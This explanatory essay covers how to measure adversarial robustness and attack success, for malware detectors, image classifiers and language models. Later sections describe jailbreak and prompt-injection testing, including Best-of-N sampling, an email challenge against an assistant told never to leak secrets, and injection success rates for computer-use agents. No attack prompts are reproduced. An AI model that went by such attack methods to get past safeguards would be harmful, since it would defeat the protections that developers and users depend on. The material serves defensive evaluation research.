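Neither evaluator has made a mistake, and collecting more emails in the same proportions would not make the two figures agree. The mix of emails can also determine which of two filters looks better. If the attack gets 30% of each type past a rival filter, the rival looks worse on the first collection and better on the second.

### 576 attacks on seven datasets

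The dataset also affects which attack works best. Most known attacks combine a few interchangeable parts, such as the score that guides the search, the rule for choosing which features to change, and whether to start from a random point. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2023) combined these parts in every possible way, producing 576 attacks, of which only eight were already known.

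The attacks were tested on seven datasets. Three contained images (handwritten digits, clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10), two contained records of network traffic, and the other two described phishing websites and malware. For each dataset, the attacks were ranked by how close they came to the lowest model accuracy that any attack achieved at each budget. No attack was best at every budget.

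Sheatsley and colleagues compared the rankings from each pair of datasets using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. When they measured an attack by the number of features it changed, the rankings were similar for most datasets. When they measured it by the largest change to any feature, the rankings for digits and clothing were almost identical, as were those for the two network datasets, but rankings for different kinds of data were less similar. The CIFAR-10 ranking was not similar to that of any other dataset, whichever measure they used.

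Sheatsley and colleagues attribute this to the size of the CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 features, compared with 784 for the images of digits and clothing. That is plausible, but CIFAR-10 was the only dataset with images that large, and colour photographs also differ from digits in other ways.

The target model's training also mattered. On images of digits, with Euclidean distance as the measure, the ten best attacks against an ordinary model had a median rank of 445th out of 576 against a model trained on attacked images. An evaluator who chose an attack by testing on an undefended model could therefore have picked one of the worst for the defended model.

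The score that guides the attack's search may be part of the reason. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy, a common score, beat one alternative in 96% of comparisons on defended models, 45 percentage points more than on ordinary models. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that it did so well partly because the defended models had been trained against attacks that used the same score.

All 576 attacks had full access to the model and could change features freely. The results for network traffic and malware therefore include changes that a real attacker could not make without breaking the program or connection.

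### Why robust models can need more training data

An attack can succeed because the target had too few training examples, even if it had enough for ordinary use. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove this for a simple case in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Each point has *d* features and belongs to one of two classes, whose averages are the vectors θ and −θ. The entries of θ are about 1 in size, and every feature has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

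The simplest classifier learns from one example. It multiplies the example by its label, +1 or −1, and uses the resulting numbers as weights. Suppose there are 10,000 features and σ is 5. Each weight is then a true value of 1 or −1 plus noise five times as large. The classifier scores a new point by adding up 10,000 products. The true values contribute about 10,000 in the right direction, while the noise mostly cancels and leaves a typical error of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right.

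Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.5, a tenth of the ordinary noise. The attacker moves each feature against the sign of its weight, so the changes add up instead of cancelling and lower the score by 0.5 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Noise has made the weights about four times too large on average, so the score falls by about 20,000, from +10,000 to −10,000, and nearly every point is misclassified.

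Averaging 25 examples instead of using one cuts the noise in each weight from 5 to 1. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,800, which is too little for the attack to succeed.

Schmidt and colleagues prove the general result for noise up to a constant times *d*^(1/4). One example is enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%. If the attacker may change each feature by up to ε, then apart from very small values of ε, the number of examples that suffices for the same error under attack grows in proportion to

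ε²√*d*.

With fewer than ε²√*d*/log *d* examples, ignoring a constant factor, no learning algorithm produces a classifier that does much better than guessing under attack.

If every feature is instead either +1 or −1, one example is again enough, because a classifier can undo any change smaller than 1 by rounding each feature to the nearer value. MNIST's handwritten digits are close to this case because most of their pixels are almost black or almost white. When Schmidt and colleagues added a similar rounding step to a network, the network needed far fewer training digits to become robust. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

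Their other experiments fit this pattern. Training on attacked images gave about 90% robust accuracy on MNIST but only 47% on CIFAR-10, even though the CIFAR-10 model correctly classified nearly all the attacked images it had trained on. On a dataset of more than 600,000 house-number images, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

A defence may work on MNIST because the digits are black and white, or fail on CIFAR-10 only because it was trained on too few photographs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) is consistent with the second possibility. It reports 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, using better synthetic training images, a better balance between model and dataset size, and more computation. Because these changes were made together, the gain can't be attributed to data alone.

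The same paper found that people also failed to classify many of the attacked images that its best model got wrong. In those cases the attack had spoiled the picture, so counting the model's answer as an error made the defence look weaker than it was.

### Where the test data come from

Researchers in computer security rarely have a random sample of the data their systems will process in use. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* examined 30 papers from four leading conferences. In 90% of them, the data were at least partly unrepresentative of the real problem, a flaw called sampling bias. More than half relied at least partly on laboratory tests without discussing the practical limits.

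To measure the effect of sampling bias, the researchers behind *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* built two sets of Android apps. Both contained the same 10,000 harmless apps from the Google Play store. One also had 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores, and the other had 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. They trained and tested two kinds of detector on each set:

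| Detector's features | Malware missed, Chinese stores | Malware missed, Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 3.6% | 15.4% |
| Opseqs | 11.7% | 26.6% |

Every malicious app that a detector misses is a successful attack, even if its author made no effort to evade detection. With Drebin's features, the attack success rate more than quadrupled when the malware came from the same store as the harmless apps. The web address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned to recognise the store. Overall accuracy barely reflected the problem, falling only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless.

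Researchers can easily create this bias by accident. About 80% of the apps in AndroZoo, a large public collection, come from Google Play, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten virus scanners come from Chinese stores. A researcher who draws harmless and malicious apps from AndroZoo at random will therefore mostly get the two groups from different stores.

Laboratory data can also make an attack too easy to spot. One public dataset records 119 minutes of traffic on a small network during a simulated infection by Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices. When the attack begins, the number of packets changes sharply and the harmless traffic seems to stop. A detector made of several neural networks caught 88.2% of the malicious packets with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. A rule that only counted packets in a ten-second window caught 99.6%. Neither figure reliably predicts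 how well a detector would find an infection hidden in ordinary traffic.

### Testing on the past

Malware changes over time, so it matters when the training and test samples appeared. Cross-validation ignores dates, so a detector may be trained on apps from 2016 and tested on apps from 2014. Malware also comes in families of similar programs. If one member of a family is in the training data, the detector can easily recognise other members in the test data, but in real use it would meet new families with no members in its training data.

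*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) used 129,728 Android apps, about 10% of them malicious, to compare cross-validation with training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from the next two years. An extended version of the study, also titled *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), used 259,230 apps and four years of test data. Both studies report the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

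| Study | Detector | Cross-validation | Trained only on earlier apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendlebury and colleagues | Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Pendlebury and colleagues | MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Kan and colleagues | Drebin | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Kan and colleagues | DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The ranking of the detectors changed too. By the best scores in the original papers, MaMaDroid was ahead of both Drebin and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features. In Pendlebury and colleagues' time-ordered test, MaMaDroid came last and DeepDrebin came first with a score of 0.64, although Drebin did better for the first few months. In Kan and colleagues' longer test, which used only the 10,000 most informative features, Drebin was ahead of DeepDrebin again. The ranking can therefore change from one test to another even when the data is in time order.

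MaMaDroid originally scored up to 0.99 on a test set in which 86% of the apps were malicious. As with Cárdenas and Baras's intrusion detector, a higher share of malicious cases means that a larger share of the alarms are correct, which raises the F1 score even if the detector stays the same. In Pendlebury and colleagues' time-ordered test, a version of MaMaDroid trained on a set that was 90% malware scored 0.30 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.96 when 90% were.

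They propose three rules for a realistic test. Every training app must be older than every test app. The harmless and malicious test apps must come from the same period, since a detector might otherwise learn to tell old apps from new ones. The share of malware in the test set must be close to its share in real use. They put that share at about 10% for Android, after finding estimates from 6% to 18.8%.

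The lower scores have several possible causes, including new kinds of malware, changes in Android and deliberate evasion. Malware authors in 2015 had not seen the researchers' detectors, so the time-ordered results do not measure what an adaptive attacker could do.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker who has less data than the researchers had may be much less successful. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* discusses a published attack on a system that searches a hospital's access logs for improper use of patient records. In the attack, a dishonest employee who wants to open one record unnoticed makes other requests to disguise it.

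When the attacker could see the whole log, the request for the record escaped detection 77% of the time and the covering requests escaped 100% of the time. When the attacker could see only part of the log, these rates fell to 70% for the request for the record and 25% for the covering requests. An evaluator who measured only the request for the record would conclude that limiting the attacker's data had a modest effect, and would miss that the covering requests were now detected 75% of the time.

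Even part of the log may be more than an employee could know. The average week had 82,498 requests, and 30% of that is about 24,700. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would account for about 140 requests.

### Comparing success rates for language models

Researchers who attack language models often use success rates to say that one model is safer or one attack stronger than another. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence often doesn't support such claims. Two rates are comparable only if they measure the same kind of success and measure it accurately.

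Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival called GCG. For their own attack, Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses to each harmful request, used a program to pick the most promising one and checked whether it succeeded. For GCG, they generated only one response per request. The two rates therefore measure different things, and some or all of the gap could come from the extra attempts. In a separate test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests to a Llama 2 model without using any attack, and 83% of the requests succeeded within 50 tries each.

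Attack success rates can also mislead when the test prompts do not ask for anything harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 prompts that were supposed to break AI companies' rules. Between 31% and 52% of the prompts, depending on the model, counted as successes without an attack. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which the rules do not forbid on any reasonable reading. They judged that only one of ten prompts about political activities clearly asked for something OpenAI prohibited. The study that introduced the prompts had reported success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models. Those rates mostly show that the models answered borderline or permitted questions.

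Even with good prompts and equal numbers of attempts, the judge may make different mistakes on different models. Suppose an attack really succeeds with probability α. If the judge recognises a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of the failures, the expected measured rate is

*t*α + *f*(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because *t* is 76% and *f* is 16% for the first model, but 90% and 30% for the second. To recover the true rate, an evaluator needs to know *t* and *f* for each model, not just the judge's overall accuracy, and can then subtract *f* from the measured rate and divide by *t* − *f*.

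The choice of judge can reverse a comparison between two models. In one published study, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested such judges against more than 6,400 human labels of responses from four models under several attacks. On average, the judges performed "only slightly better than a random coin-flip". They had done well in earlier tests, but attacks can produce strange text unlike the examples in those tests, and models differ in how they write. Some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are also harder to recognise.

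The study found that these errors especially benefited Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. This gives the attack many chances to find a harmless response that the judge mistakenly rates as harmful.

The coin-flip result is based on human labels of responses that another automated judge had already called harmful. This selection left out most of the plain refusals, and the remaining cases were unusually hard, so the result does not mean that judges are wrong about half of all responses. But these cases also determine a reported success rate, because an evaluator counts only the responses that a judge calls harmful.

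### Prompt sets that go out of date

A fixed set of attack prompts makes models easier to compare, but it becomes less useful over time. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, gives three reasons: developers patch their models against the particular prompts that used to work, prompts leak into the data used to train models to refuse, and attackers invent methods that the set doesn't include. A newer model may then look safe because it has learned to refuse the test prompts.

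A falling success rate on an old set of attack prompts may therefore mean that developers have made the model safer in general, or only against those prompts. An evaluator can learn more by writing new prompts of the same types. If the new prompts work and the old ones fail, the improvement was probably narrow.

*Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) proposes benchmarks that evaluators can renew easily. Software generates a large pool of attack prompts, and an algorithm selects an effective subset. Evaluators test every model on the same prompts, so the comparison is fair, and they can repeat the process when the set becomes too easy. The expensive search runs only once, when the benchmark is built, which saves money but means that nobody adapts the attack to the model under test. Nasr and colleagues found that defences can stop nearly all prepared attacks and still fail against adaptive ones.

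### What each remedy removes

Testing on several datasets shows how much a result changes with the source of the data, if the sources differ enough. Some of Sheatsley and colleagues' rankings barely change between digits and clothing but change greatly on CIFAR-10. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* recommends analysing different sources separately and not merging incompatible ones, since merging led the Android detectors to recognise the app store.

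Splitting data by time removes the advantage of training on samples from the future. Similarly, prompts written after a language model's training ended cannot have leaked into its training data. A time split still covers only one period, and the next malware family may be easier or harder to detect than the last.

A shared benchmark can give every evaluator the same test cases, attacks, budget and judge. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes one from MLCommons, an industry and research consortium. It has 24 prompts for each of 11 kinds of harm, such as violent crime and privacy violations. Each model receives every prompt both plain and inside known jailbreaks, and the same judges assess the responses. Comparing the two sets of responses avoids crediting a jailbreak for prompts that work without one. MLCommons keeps the jailbreaks secret, partly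 so that developers cannot tune their models to them.

Across eight models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack. Maple and colleagues report an average rise of about 21 percentage points for the three smallest models. If each model counts equally, these three account for the entire average rise of 7.57 points, and the other five together lower it slightly. A different selection of models would therefore have given a very different average. Three larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. They may be robust, or they may have failed to interpret the altered prompts or refused them because the prompts resembled jailbreaks.

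The shared judge is still a source of error. Maple and colleagues found that their language-model judges tended to call safe responses unsafe, and a judge used for every model may still make different errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend publishing a judge's error rates separately for each model and attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also offers a set of requests whose responses are easier to judge. Using this set makes the measurement more reliable but leaves out requests on which harm is hard to recognise.

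Results reported separately for each type of case don't depend on the mix of types. In the spam example, a company that receives 60% pill advertisements and 40% fake invoices can calculate its own rate as 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 60% = 30%, which differs from the rate in either collection. The two filters are equally good at that mix, and the rival is better if the share of invoices is higher. The calculation assumes that the invoices in the test resemble the ones the company receives. If they don't, dividing the cases into narrower types may help, but each type will then contain fewer cases.

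These remedies remove some known differences between tests and make others visible, but an evaluator still cannot tell from them how well an attacker with different data or a new method would do.

### What one successful attack proves

A successful attack reveals a weakness even if the dataset is unrepresentative. In the spam example, the second collection may contain far too many fake invoices, but the designer still learns of 48 that got past the filter. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of attack tests as an "existence proof", which requires no success rate and no claim about other cases.

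An attack proves that a system is vulnerable only if it really succeeded. A person should confirm the success if the judge is unreliable, and check that the altered input still does what the attacker wanted. If people can no longer recognise an altered image, a classifier's error on it does not prove much about the classifier. The result also applies to the version and settings of the system that the evaluator attacked.

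A weakness found in one model may also affect others. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian example, if there are too few training examples, the same small change can make any classifier trained on them misclassify a large share of new points. A designer who switches to another learning algorithm but keeps the same training data would then still have the weakness.

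## What attack results can support about a system in use

One confirmed attack proves that a system has a weakness. But a company about to release a system has usually fixed the weaknesses it knows of, so most of its evidence is failed attacks, which are much harder to interpret. Herley (2016) writes in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that "things can be declared insecure by observation, but not the reverse".

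Herley reports using a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That doesn't prove the password is secure, because somebody may guess it tomorrow. It also doesn't refute the claim that somebody will eventually guess it, because that claim has no deadline.

The asymmetry also affects which defences companies keep. One successful attack shows that a set of defences is insufficient, but no observation can show that a defence is unnecessary, because that would require a system known to be secure without it. Herley concludes that companies can always find a reason to add a defence but never get evidence that they could safely drop one.

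*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that finding an input that makes a model fail does not establish how often the model fails. Evaluators have to measure the failure rate separately.

### Claims with stated limits

Security researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by claiming less. Carlini and colleagues argue that without an adversary model, a claim about a defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Specifying one allows a fair test of the claim. Suppose a designer says that a filter will catch at least 900 of 1,000 given spam emails, whichever three words the spammer changes in each. An attacker can refute this claim by getting 101 of the emails through while changing only three words in each.

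A tester can sometimes confirm such a claim as well. The four-word spam filter from earlier sections has only 16 possible inputs, so a tester can try them all. With 20,000 words, there are about 1.3 trillion ways to choose three to change, so the tester needs a proof or a more efficient search.

Herley accepts that people can check whether a system meets stated goals, but a system that meets every goal can still be attacked successfully if the attacker does something the goals did not cover. Herley and van Oorschot (2017), in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, make the same point about proofs, which establish only what follows from their assumptions. They borrow an example from economics, in which a formula for falling bodies that assumes a vacuum works well for a brick and badly for a feather. The formula does not specify which objects are like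 bricks, so people have to find out by dropping some and measuring.

If a designer wrongly assumes that attackers cannot do something, the first attacker who does it exposes the mistake, but Herley argues that no observation can ever disprove an assumption that attackers can do something. This is strictly true, but it slightly understates how useful evidence can be. For example, researchers who made fake fingerprints found that many matched worse than a real finger. This gave designers a good reason to stop assuming that every fake is perfect, although it did not prove that nobody could make a perfect one.

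### What a run of failed attempts shows

Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts to attack a system and all of them fail. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is about 4.9%, and it is lower for higher success rates. A tester whose 300 attempts all fail can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 1%. For any large number *n* of attempts that all fail, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/*n*.

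A rate of 1% is not very reassuring, though. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at that rate succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

To be 95% confident that an attacker who makes 100 attempts has at most a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, a tester must show that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.01%. That takes about 30,000 test attempts, all of which fail. If the attacker can make a million attempts, it takes about 300 million.

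Even these figures hold only if the attacker's attempts resemble the tester's and neither learns anything from their attempts. A combination lock with four wheels of ten digits has 10,000 combinations. A tester who tries 300 at random has a 97% chance of failing every time, and can then correctly conclude that random guesses succeed less than 1% of the time. That figure doesn't apply to a thief who can feel a click when a wheel reaches the right digit, because that thief has to try at most 40 positions.

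Attackers of language models can often tell when they are making progress, for example when a changed prompt brings the model closer to complying. They can also choose where to attack. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant and try to make it leak a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6, with a short list of instructions telling it never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email.

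If those 6,000 emails had been independent attempts of the kind a future attacker will make, the success rate would be below about 0.05%. Willison warns that the result guarantees nothing against someone with a more sophisticated approach. VentureBeat's article on Anthropic's published test results gives figures for the same model in other settings, which nobody could have worked out from the email challenge. In a restricted coding environment, an attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1% had succeeded by the 200th attempt.

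### Why repeated attempts don't follow the simple formula

Developers increasingly report how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. The formula for independent attempts predicts these figures badly. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces results for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a different benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan:

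| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |

As in CAISI's tests with 25 repetitions, the measured figures are lower than the formula predicts because some cases are harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack works half the time in 10 of 100 cases and never in the other 90. Its success rate on one attempt is 5%. The formula predicts 40% after ten attempts, but the real figure is just under 10%, because extra attempts don't help in the other 90 cases.

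An evaluator who relied on the formula would therefore overestimate how much repeating an attack helps. They could also underestimate an attacker who improves the attack after each failure, so a low success rate on the first attempt is little protection against such an attacker.

Attack success needs to be measured at several numbers of attempts, because a single score doesn't show whether a persistent attacker would soon get through. Few developers publish such figures. VentureBeat found in a comparison that Anthropic reported results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts for Claude Opus 4.8 on one benchmark, and for 1 and 200 attempts in its coding and computer-use tests. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks.

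### Forecasting from small tests

Nobody can run 300 million test attacks before every release, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict from a few hundred or thousand queries how a model will behave over a much larger number.

A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produced a refusal in the test might produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Their method uses this chance, which they call the query's elicitation probability. From it, the tester can see how close each query came even if none succeeded, which a record of success or failure wouldn't show. Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the forecast concentrates on those.

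The tester first estimates the elicitation probability *p* of every test query, either by sampling many answers or by directly calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer. The tester converts each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*, then plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, fits a straight line and extends it. The straight line is an assumption drawn from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples, in which it is one of three possible patterns.

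With a straight line, −log *p* for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻³. Then −log₁₀ *p* has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of three quarters. The next two values are 2.25 and about 1.69, so the forecast probability is about 0.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000.

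Small probabilities also add up. If *n* queries have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_n, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*_n).

If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, a million queries will produce at least one 63% of the time. Jones and colleagues found in experiments that the total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed.

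The forecasts were tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries per substance. Each forecast used a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

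These experiments mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. Their predictions of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

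All of this assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will be representative for many kinds of risk, but acknowledge that attackers may adjust their queries to the model. Attackers also have a strong incentive to supply rare kinds of input that the test set lacks, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that the forecast will tend to be too low if the system in use receives one.

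Later work makes the estimates more precise but keeps the same assumption. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), slightly rewording a query without changing its meaning can change the chance of a harmful answer, so a figure for a single query is a poor guide. Estimates from many queries accurately predicted the risk on unseen queries. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often a behaviour reaches a given severity, again for a specified distribution of prompts.

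Forecasts like these suit failures that ordinary users run into, and misuse by people who try obvious questions. A developer can sample such queries from a trial release. Against attackers who search for weaknesses, an adaptive attack is the better test, although Jones and colleagues note that it may find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others because the search didn't cover the inputs that cause them.

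### Bounds from above and below

For some systems, evaluators can put bounds on robust accuracy instead of extrapolating. If they fix the test images and the limit on the attacker's changes, a classifier's robust accuracy is a definite number, even if nobody can calculate it. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on that number, because a certificate for an image proves that no allowed attack on it can succeed. The share of images still classified correctly under the best known attack is an upper bound, because each successful attack proves that the classifier fails on that image.

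Researchers often use the photographs of CIFAR-10 and let the attacker change every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report both bounds for a network they designed to be easy to certify. During training, the network learned partly by imitating a "teacher" network, which had trained on attacked images in the usual way. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists the most robust networks by attack results alone:

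| Network | Accuracy without an attack | Certified (lower bound) | Under attack (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained for certification | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% |
| Its teacher | 73.55% | About 0% | 41.99% |
| First on RobustBench | 93.68% | Not listed | 73.71% |

The two bounds for the first network are less than one percentage point apart, which leaves only about 85 of the 10,000 test images undecided. The attack and the certificate can also be checked against each other. If an attack had pushed accuracy below 35.84%, either the proof or the code would have been wrong.

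The bounds for the teacher are too far apart to give a good estimate of its robustness. The verification tool could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The tool's failure does not show that the teacher is weak, since the teacher withstood every attack in the test on 42% of images. A designer must therefore choose between a network whose robustness is almost exactly known and one that is probably somewhat more robust and much more accurate on ordinary images.

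The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is even wider among the record results for this limit. The best certified accuracy in the researchers' comparison was 40.39%, from a network with a special architecture. The RobustBench leader, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed first in June 2026, keeps 73.71% under attack. These figures come from different networks, so they are not lower and upper bounds on one network's accuracy, but they show how much accuracy a designer currently gives up for a proof.

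An upper bound can fall when somebody finds a better attack. The network ranked second on RobustBench kept 75.28% accuracy under the standard AutoAttack tests, enough for first place, but an attack adapted to its design cut this to 73.10%. Tramèr and colleagues broke a defence in 2020 that keeps only the largest values in each layer, and its accuracy on the same leaderboard fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when the search ran from more starting points. Better verification tools can raise a lower bound, which falls only if somebody finds an error in the proof.

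Neither bound covers an attacker who goes beyond the 8/255 limit. Together they can establish how the network performs under the adversary model, but they are not evidence that real attackers will keep to that model.

### Arguments for releasing a system

Developers of large language models have no useful lower bound on robustness. Shi and colleagues state that formal worst-case guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings. They do not claim that Gemini is truly robust, because nobody can list every possible attack. They aim to make attacks harder and more expensive, with defences at every layer from the model to the hardware.

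Developers deciding whether to release a model have to combine several kinds of imperfect evidence. In industries such as nuclear power, engineers set out this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* for a hypothetical AI developer. In it, a red team first estimates how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then uses that estimate to model how far the extra effort would discourage misuse.

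The second step needs information that the red team can't supply. Suppose getting past the safeguards takes 50 hours of work, and 1,000 people a year want to do it. If 5% are willing to spend 50 hours, 50 people will succeed, and if 20% are, 200 will. Attack tests can measure the 50 hours, but the number of people and the share willing to spend that long are guesses, much like the weights in the ADVISE simulations. The calculation also assumes that each person has to do the full 50 hours of work. If one person publishes a working prompt, the next may need only a few minutes.

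The UK AI Security Institute's guidance, *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025), describes a procedure for building this kind of argument. Developers state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, collect evidence that they are sufficient, plan how to reassess them after release, and explain why the evidence and the plan are enough. Writing the requirements down first makes the claim testable in the way Carlini and colleagues ask for, and gives outsiders something specific to dispute. The developer still decides which attackers to plan for, and an attacker the developer did not plan for can defeat safeguards that passed every test.

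The adversarial machine learning report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, by Vassilev and colleagues, provides a common vocabulary for describing an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. If two developers use it, a reader can see whether they tested against similar attackers. An evaluator can also work through its categories to find known types of attack that were left out, but this does not make the adversary model complete, because a taxonomy can only classify attacks that people have thought of.

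Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is an example of how a developer combines these elements. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. It therefore treated the model as if it could and applied the matching protections: classifiers that check conversations in real time, controls on who is exempt from them, a bug bounty, threat intelligence, rapid response to new jailbreaks, and security against model theft. Anthropic concludes that the remaining risk of catastrophe is "low but still not negligible".

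Assuming that the model is dangerous means that the conclusion no longer depends on a capability test that may have underestimated the model. The conclusion then depends more on the protections, and therefore on what attackers can do against them. In a separate Risk Report, which it updates regularly, Anthropic describes how capabilities, adversary models and protections fit together for all its models.

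A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. It brings in people with skills and ideas that the developer's staff may lack, and can continue for as long as the system is in use. Receiving few reports is encouraging only if capable people tried hard and would have reported what they found. Someone who can earn more by using or selling a jailbreak has a reason to keep it secret, so the attackers who matter most may be the least likely to take part.

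### Watching the system after release

Monitoring replaces some guesses about attackers with observations. A developer can see which attacks people attempt, add them to the next round of tests, and block a method before many others copy it. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries as a warning of how close a model is to a serious failure. Forecasts that a developer keeps updating with such data should also lose less accuracy when users' behaviour changes.

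Usage records can also help a developer assess reports of a successful attack. After a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples. According to SecurityWeek, it concluded that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general, already public information. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage more widely and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

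That review is better evidence than a laboratory test for the claim that real attackers had not yet succeeded, but it depends on the developer recognising dangerous content. An attacker who splits a request into harmless-looking parts, or spreads it over several accounts, may leave nothing that a reviewer would notice. The phishing detector had a similar weakness, because it sent experts only the pages it was uncertain about and not those it confidently accepted.

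A quiet period is also hard to interpret when attacks are rare. Herley says that if an attack affects one user in a million each year, it would probably take millions of users and several years to show that a countermeasure works. Without a countermeasure, a service with a million users would expect one victim a year, and would have none in about 37% of years. A developer who added a safeguard and then saw no attacks for a year could easily credit the safeguard for what was only chance.

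Monitoring is a reactive defence, so it works only if the developer can respond before the damage is done. Willison thinks that training against prompt injection has made attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying a system in which one successful injection could cause irreversible damage. A developer can limit what such a system can do, for example by letting an assistant draft emails but requiring the user to send them. An attacker may still control what the assistant writes, but must also get the user to send it.
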